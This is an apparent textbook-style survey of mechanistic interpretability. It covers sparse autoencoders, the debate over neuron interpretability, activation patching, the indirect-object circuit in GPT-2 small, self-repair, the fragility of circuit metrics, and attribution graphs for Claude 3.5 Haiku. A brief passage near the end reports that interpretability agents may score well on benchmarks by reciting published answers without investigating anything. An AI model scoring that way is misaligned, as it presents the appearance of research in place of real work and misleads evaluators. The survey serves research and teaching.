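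Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens reveals the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. For example, a prompt might ask for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima. "Peru" is in neither the question nor the answer, so if the lens shows it in a middle layer, that suggests the model took that step. This test requires experimenters to name the variable beforehand, so it gives less assurance about a plausible word that the lens shows on a prompt where nobody knows what to expect. Anthropic asks readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

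### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and lenses need a list of properties or words to look for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

The vector f has many more entries than x, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature, usually fixed at length 1. Training minimises the average of

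‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

over activations from a large body of text. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing x. The second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to break a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of them much easier to describe than the neurons.

The loss doesn't depend on what the network does with x, and it can be lower for the wrong variables. Suppose a network has one direction for "red" and another at right angles to it for "triangle". On a red triangle, two separate features with activation 1 add 2λ to the loss. A single "red triangle" feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with activation √2 and adds about 1.41λ. If red triangles are common and the list has room, the autoencoder can lower its loss by adding this feature, even though the network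 doesn't have it.

Making an autoencoder larger changes which features it finds. Anthropic's researchers found that one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger autoencoder, one of them mostly for digits. They called this feature splitting. The features also depend on the random seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, which differed only in their starting weights, shared only about 30% of their roughly 131,000 features. Each might have found a different sample of a much bigger set of real features, but even then neither list could serve as the definitive list of the network's variables.

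In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and scored the features with a standard automated procedure. In this procedure, one language model writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it, and another uses the description to pick out further such passages. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers. A random network's activations still carry information about which token it received, and text is full of patterns, so an autoencoder can find clear features of the text in a network that has learned nothing. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. A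 commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* relays the view of several specialists that Heap's results are valid but partly due to the labelling procedure. If they are right, the results count less against autoencoders, but the scores are also weaker evidence in their favour.

Autoencoders also lose information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the best reconstructions then available reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute. Newer autoencoders may do better, but the information they lose could still include steps of the pathway.

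Another doubt is whether features keep their meaning as they get stronger and combine by addition, as sparse autoencoders assume. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered the model towards one task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show that naturally occurring features behave this way, but they do show that a direction can have different meanings at different strengths.

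### The case for neurons

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In a small model Anthropic studied in 2023, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputed the evidence for this. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to assemble that evidence at OpenAI. In the best-known circuit, from the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons and then be recovered by later neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word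 post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now interprets it as detecting a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the original model's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% of the retrained model's. Smaller versions had neurons for broader categories, such as all cars, but did not combine unrelated things.

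Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to "recursive generalization", in which training repeatedly extends what a neuron detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated things because the observer lacks the concept that connects them. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that someone who had never heard of entropy would think it measured several unrelated things, including the mixing of two gases.

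This argument needs care, because people can find a link between almost any two topics after the fact. Watching a neuron develop during training provides much better evidence than devising an explanation for the finished neuron. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

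In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

### How Goodfire tested its neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, tested the claim more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. At each layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

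The test did not alter the one expert in each layer that processes every token. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculates that the model in fact kept about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included. The same analysis measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within a 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation that lists 286,000 active neurons for one token is sparse only in relative terms. A small percentage rise in loss can also hide real damage because, as Bushnaq points out, a good model needs much more training for each further reduction in loss.

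For the second test, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones it affects, and grouped its strong activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some were genuinely polysemantic.

In the third test, AI agents experimented on a neuron and wrote a description of it, which a judge model then used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The agents described one neuron as firing on the percent sign in talk of "the 1%" and wealth inequality. Random text seldom mentions that subject, so a vaguer description such as "economics" or "percentages" might have scored nearly as well. A harder comparison would use near misses, such as 1% milk, the top 10% of earners, or an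 essay on inequality that never uses the phrase "the 1%".

Two other checks of the descriptions were stricter. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and substituted values that a model had guessed for each token from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The figure is for strong activations, which they say account for most of a neuron's influence. In the second check, agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

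testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, would like to know which texts the tests used, and suggests trying patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, and attempts to break its safeguards. These matter because people want interpretability most for behaviour that nobody anticipated. Among the replies that *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* relays from MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of a top model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but no significant change to the big picture.

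Goodfire benefits if people believe that models are readable, because it sells interpretability products and has reportedly held talks with OpenAI (The Information, *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*). Some support for that belief comes from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but they worked in a fellowship at Anthropic, which has invested in Goodfire.

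### What a label establishes

Shone and Dunlap also show that a good label for a neuron's inputs can leave out what the neuron does. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the word "John" to the output both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but its effect on the output is always the same. Similarly, a symbol in a program gets part of its meaning from the rules that use it, so a description of its inputs alone is incomplete.

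A label may also be too coarse for the symbol it is meant to define. The rule for the war sentence uses S, the last two digits of the start year, which has a hundred possible values. If the label "start years" perfectly predicts when a neuron in GPT-2 small fires, the neuron distinguishes start years from other text. But its activation might still be the same for 1732 and 1764, and it would have to differ between them if the neuron stood for S.

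Even if an observer can read the year from the activation every time, the later MLPs might still get the year from somewhere else. Finding out whether they do requires changing the activation.

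## Changing internal activations to find the parts that matter

Researchers who change activations often describe their results in terms of causal mediation, an idea from statistics. A drug can act on a disease directly, but it can also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, and mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through it from the rest of the drug's effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the attention heads and neurons of language models as mediators between the prompt and the prediction.

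They studied gender bias, mainly in several sizes of GPT-2. In their example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio is 13.1. The total effect of replacing "nurse" with "man" is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The average total effect over 2,873 such sentences was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training.

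A total effect is causal evidence, because the experimenter changed the input and saw the output change. *CEBaB* (2022) concerns the causal effects of real-world concepts on the behaviour of language-processing models. For example, an experimenter might change only the opinion of the food in a restaurant review and compare the ratings a model predicts for the two versions. The comparison can establish that the predicted rating depends on the opinion of the food, but it does not show how the effect passes through the network.

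To find the route, let y(x, z) be the output when the prompt is x and a chosen component has the value z, and let z(x) be the value the component normally takes on prompt x. Changing the prompt from x to x′ then has these effects:

total effect = y(x′, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x))

direct effect = y(x′, z(x)) − y(x, z(x))

indirect effect = y(x, z(x′)) − y(x, z(x)).

The direct effect comes from changing the prompt while the component keeps its old value. The indirect effect comes from keeping the prompt the same and giving only the component its new value. Vig and colleagues also divide each difference by y(x, z(x)) because their bias ratio varies greatly between sentences.

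These measurements distinguish networks A and B, whose input attributions were identical. When a stays at 3 and b rises from 5 to 8, the total effect is 3 in both networks. In network A, which computes a + ReLU(b − a), the indirect effect through the hidden unit is 3 and the direct effect is 0. In network B, which computes b + ReLU(a − b), the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 3.

In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found that changing 10 attention heads had as large an effect on gender bias as changing all 144. Most of the influential heads were in the middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, and a small group can match the total by leaving such heads out. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), this study popularised the search for responsible components when most interpretability research on language models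 was still correlational.

### Ablation, patching and paths

An ablation can replace a component's output with zero, its mean over a set of inputs, or its value on a different input, called a resampled value. Zero is simple but arbitrary. If one number in a head's output is usually close to 5, later components may rely on that 5 as a constant, and setting it to 0 can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean and resampled values avoid much of this problem because they remove only information that varies across the chosen inputs. In the war sentence, replacing a head's output with its mean over many sentences of the same form would remove the particular start year but keep the information that an end year comes next.

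In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) demonstrate activation patching on a transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. They ran the network on a recording of rain but replaced the first MLP's output with the one it had produced for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network's answer changed from rain to vacuum cleaner. Patching the second or third MLP instead also changed the answer, so a successful patch does not show that the patched component is the only place where the information can enter.

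Patching works in two directions, which can give different results. An experimenter can put values from a corrupted prompt into a normal run and see whether the right answer disappears, or put values from the normal prompt into a corrupted run and see whether it comes back. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still works, but restoring one brings the answer back. If the answer needs both heads, corrupting either one destroys it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. An experimenter who tries only one direction will therefore miss either redundant heads or heads that work together.

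Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component at once, so it doesn't reveal which of them used it. Path patching tests a single connection, say from head h to head r:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and save all activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with h's output from the changed prompt. Hold every other attention head at its original output, but let the MLPs recompute.
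3. Save the input that r receives in this run. It differs from the original only because of what reached r from h without passing through another head.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give r the saved input, and let everything after r recompute.

The change in the final output measures how much the connection from h to r matters. If the receiver r is the logits, this change is h's direct effect on the prediction.

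### Attribution patching and automated search

Patching every component separately requires a run of the model for each, and there are far more connections than components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If f(x) is a component's activation on the original input, f(x̃) its activation on the other input, and M a measure of the output such as a difference between two logits, then

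ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x)).

Attribution patching is a saliency calculation. Gradient-based attribution multiplies the gradient at a pixel by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline. Attribution patching does the same with an internal activation, using the activation's value on the second input as the baseline.

Attribution patching therefore shares a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues found in plain gradients. Where the output is flat around the original activation, it predicts no change, even if real patching would have a large effect. The same remedy, integrated gradients, works here too, and in 2024 Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov combined it with attribution patching.

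Researchers use such scores to find circuits automatically. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes several approaches. ACDC (Arthur Conmy and colleagues, 2023) works backwards from the output, ablating each connection in turn to see whether it matters. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can remove while keeping the output close to the original. Edge attribution patching applies the formula above to every connection and keeps those with the highest scores. These methods all return a list of parts, and a researcher still has to work out what the parts do.

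### The indirect-object circuit

Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues (2022), most of them at Redwood Research, manually found the most-studied circuit in a language model. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how GPT-2 small completes prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

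They measured performance by subtracting the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. For ablations, they replaced activations with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". These averages keep the grammar but remove the information about which name appears twice.

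A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this rule.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
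| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and pass on the same position by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At "to", read from the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little until the name movers are gone, then mostly copy names in their place |

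They found these heads by working backwards from the logits. Path patching from every head to the output showed that three heads pushed the output strongly towards "Mary" and two pushed it strongly away. The three attended to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. To test whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The other two heads passed the same test when the sign of their output was reversed. They may keep the model's predictions from being overconfident.

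Next, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that control where the name movers attend. Patching the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John". These heads might send the name to avoid or its position. Wang and colleagues tested this by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences, and found that both signals matter but position matters more. With the right position but an unrelated name, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. With the right name but the wrong position, it fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

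The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with altered positions reduced the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing which name was repeated, but not its position, produced less than 8% of that reduction. Wang and colleagues also found that, on random tokens, duplicate-token heads still attended to earlier copies of a token and previous-token heads still attended to the preceding token.

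Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, expecting the circuit to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching, they found other heads that now had a strong effect on the output. They classed the eight strongest as backup heads, though only four behave much like the original name movers.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. The gap between the model's average logit difference, F(M), and the circuit's, F(C), was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. MLPs were not ablated in this test or in any of the main experiments, so the result applies only to attention heads.

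Faithfulness can't detect missing parts that duplicate others. If a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer, one of them alone is perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model stay similar when one removes the same heads from both. For every set of heads K in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search for the worst sets found a gap of 3.09. That is 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so the model contains heads outside the circuit that can do much of the work when those inside are missing.

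Minimality requires every head to matter in some setting. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value once certain others were removed. This is a low threshold, and some heads only just exceeded it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. The less accurate account of the model therefore got the better faithfulness score.

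An explanation can also be tested by using it to predict new failures. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence that names her again, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. The model then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning "John" in the extra sentence instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the idea that the model detects duplicates but gives little evidence about which heads do so.

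### Compensation after an ablation

Ablation underestimates a component's importance if other components make up for its loss. Wang and colleagues suspected that their backup heads resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained without dropout. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner plays, and ablated one attention layer at a time. In a typical case, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the right answer.

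Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted that answer was missing. In the middle layers, the two kinds of compensation together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

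If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. It was usually partial but sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the repair, possibly 30%, comes from normalization rather than a backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up what remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and we remove a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If the remaining stream is scaled up by 2%, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. It falls by only 0.21 instead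 of 0.5, although no other head or MLP has changed its output.

More recent work suggests that some compensation is a side effect of how models normally run. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two-thirds of the model tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means pointing in opposite directions. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction to match. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also removes the correction to it, so the net loss is smaller than the layer's own output would suggest. This can't explain the backup heads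 in GPT-2 small, however, because GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern.

Because of self-repair, a component may be important even if ablating it has little effect. Self-repair is less of a problem for findings that a component does matter. Repair is usually incomplete, so ablating an important component still tends to have a measurable effect, and comparing the component's direct effect with the ablation result can reveal many of the exceptions. Removing whole groups of heads also helps, as it did when Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads.

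### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues examined seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. The studies differed in whether they ablated components or connections, what values they substituted, and whether they treated all token positions alike. They then tested the indirect-object circuit under different combinations of these choices. Wang and colleagues' method had given a score of 87%. Some reasonable alternatives gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. The version that best matched the original hypothesis, which specified connections and token positions, had a median score well over 100%.

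The score also depends on whether researchers average the logit differences before or after dividing the circuit's by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives a score of about 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these outliers, scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not explain the model's behavior on any particular prompt.

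A tiny transformer shows why there may be no single right ablation. It outputs the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". Researchers had compiled its weights from a program with a tool called Tracr, so they knew exactly what each connection did. One connection carries only the position of each token. It appears unnecessary under resampling, because swapping in activations from another input leaves positions unchanged, but essential under zero ablation, which deletes the positions and breaks the model. Automatic methods that used resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model because they were judged against a circuit that assumed zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to score connections and judged them against the correct circuit under resampling. All three methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

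Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of what defines the task. Zero ablation suits someone who wants the indirect-object circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, while mean ablation suits someone who takes that for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between the names. A faithfulness score is therefore meaningful only with the method that produced it, and scores from different papers are comparable only if their methods match.

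### Circuits that change with the data

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treated a discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample and measured how much it varied. When they patched each connection in GPT-2 small without approximation, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With edge attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the average, so the approximation added a lot of noise.

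They then ran the automatic search repeatedly on resampled versions of the same dataset. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an overlap of 0.799.

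Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. On the war-sentence task, one version of the method found a circuit of 28 connections in a small Llama model, and another found a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet each gave the same answer as the full model on about 80% of prompts. The overlaps for the indirect-object task were sometimes just as low, but they are weaker evidence of a problem. Those circuits had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on more than two-thirds of prompts, so none of them explained the model well.

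Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives every connection equal weight, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor connections that vary. They also tested only one family of search methods. The hand-built account of the indirect-object task rests on more than a ranking of connections, because Wang and colleagues tested individual heads in several ways. For automatic searches, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8, a threshold that the average circuit in their own experiments does not meet.

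### Testing the methods themselves

The most reliable way to evaluate a search method is to test it on a network whose circuit is already known. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Most were made by compiling a written program into a transformer and then training a second transformer to carry out the same computation with weights more like those that normal training produces.

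In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) extended this collection and used it to train a neural network that recognises circuits in other networks. On 16 networks set aside for testing, it had a median score of 0.946. The score is roughly the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A second method, adapted from research on explaining graph networks, scored 0.950. Older methods, including ACDC and edge attribution patching, were competitive on the same networks. These results show that searches can find a clean circuit when one exists. Ordinary training may not produce circuits this clean, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks like those in the collection.

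Nobody knows the true circuit in ordinary language models, so benchmarks compare methods by a common measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is one such benchmark, with four tasks and five models. Attribution patching and methods that learn what to remove did best at finding circuits. A separate part tests how well methods locate a specified variable inside an activation. On that test, a method that learns from labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

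*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on an open competition that used this benchmark. Since a larger circuit can match the model more easily, the organisers measured faithfulness at many circuit sizes and combined the results into one score. Entrants did particularly well by combining several search methods and by filtering out components whose contributions were unstable, which fits the finding that single searches are noisy. The scores depend on the benchmark's choice of ablation, so a high score shows only that a method finds circuits that are faithful under that ablation.

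The indirect-object task also remains a popular test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token and there is already an account of the circuit to compare with. That popularity creates a problem for testing AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent may score well by reciting a published answer without investigating anything. In a description of the circuit reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 refers to the heads that earlier publications had reported.

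### From importance to role

GPT-5 correctly names the S-inhibition heads as part of the circuit, but wrongly describes them as directly suppressing the logit for "John". According to Wang and colleagues, these heads change where the name movers attend, which in turn changes the logits. Removing the heads and measuring only the output would not distinguish the two accounts, because "John" would become more likely under both.

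The label "induction head" is well tested but can still mislead. On repeated sequences of random tokens, two of the circuit's induction heads behaved like ordinary ones and helped to continue the pattern. In the indirect-object sentences, continuing the pattern would mean predicting "went" after the second "John", but these heads instead pass the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads do this, and they left out some planned checks on the duplicate-token heads for lack of time.

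The best evidence for a role came from the experiments that separated name from position, because they changed one piece of information at a time and tested predictions about how the output would change. Similar experiments could test other parts of the account, but large gaps remain. Removing any single MLP after the first layer only slightly hurts the model's performance on the task, but removing all of them makes the model unable to do it. The rule's three steps don't explain what these MLPs contribute.

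## Case studies of pathways in large language models

Removing an MLP can show that a model depends on it, but not what it contributes, because thousands of neurons disappear at once. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to split up the MLPs of a large model and follow a single prediction through them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

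### Building an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations at one place in a network. A transcoder learns to imitate a computation. It takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a long list of features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one. If x(l) is the stream at layer l, the features' activations a(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

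a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l)), ŷ(l) = Σ D(k→l) a(k), summed over layers k ≤ l.

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any number below a threshold to 0. Training penalises active features and errors, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but here the errors are in predicting the MLP's real output. Letting a feature write to several layers simplifies the result, because a concept that successive MLPs reinforce needs only one feature. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.

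Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher. Even so, the replacement is often wrong about what the original would do. To study one prompt, they therefore correct it:

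1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns and the numbers it divides by in normalization.
2. Run the replacement model with those values fixed.
3. At every layer and token position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature pushes on each later feature and on the logits.
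5. Prune the features and connections that contribute little to the output.
6. Test what remains by changing activations in the original model.

After step 3, the corrected copy has exactly the same activations and logits as the original. This match is no evidence that the features are the right ones, because the error terms would make up the difference even if the transcoder were useless.

Fixing the attention patterns and normalization makes step 4 simple. The input to a feature t, before its threshold, is now a plain sum over earlier features s, token vectors and error terms:

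h(t) = Σ a(s) w(s→t).

Each term is one edge of the attribution graph. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets input from a "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5, and from a "say a capital" feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5. The edges are 2 and 3, so the total input is 5. Each weight is a gradient, so an edge is a gradient times an activation. The saliency method gradient × input does the same calculation between a pixel and the output.

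About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph accounted for, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain. Researchers label the features from the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote, then group related ones by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

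The graph describes the corrected copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The copy may give the right answer by a different mechanism from the original, a problem Lindsey and colleagues call mechanistic unfaithfulness. Some of the tests in step 6 cannot detect this, because when the experimenters change a feature, they hold the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, so the effects on other features in that range automatically agree with the graph. Effects on the model's output can contradict the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give these the most weight.

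### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains both a memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a two-step route through Texas. On the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin".

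Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

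They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. In the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, though places that are not US states needed stronger activations.

This route can be written as the symbolic rule capital(state(city)), where the Texas features represent the value of state(city). The swap is good evidence for that intermediate variable, since the prompt still contained "Dallas" and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. It doesn't establish how much the model normally relies on the two-step route, because the model also has the shortcut and the experimenters pushed the features to values they would not usually take.

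### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph splits into paths that work at different precisions. On the low-precision path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths meet at the last position, and the model answers 95.

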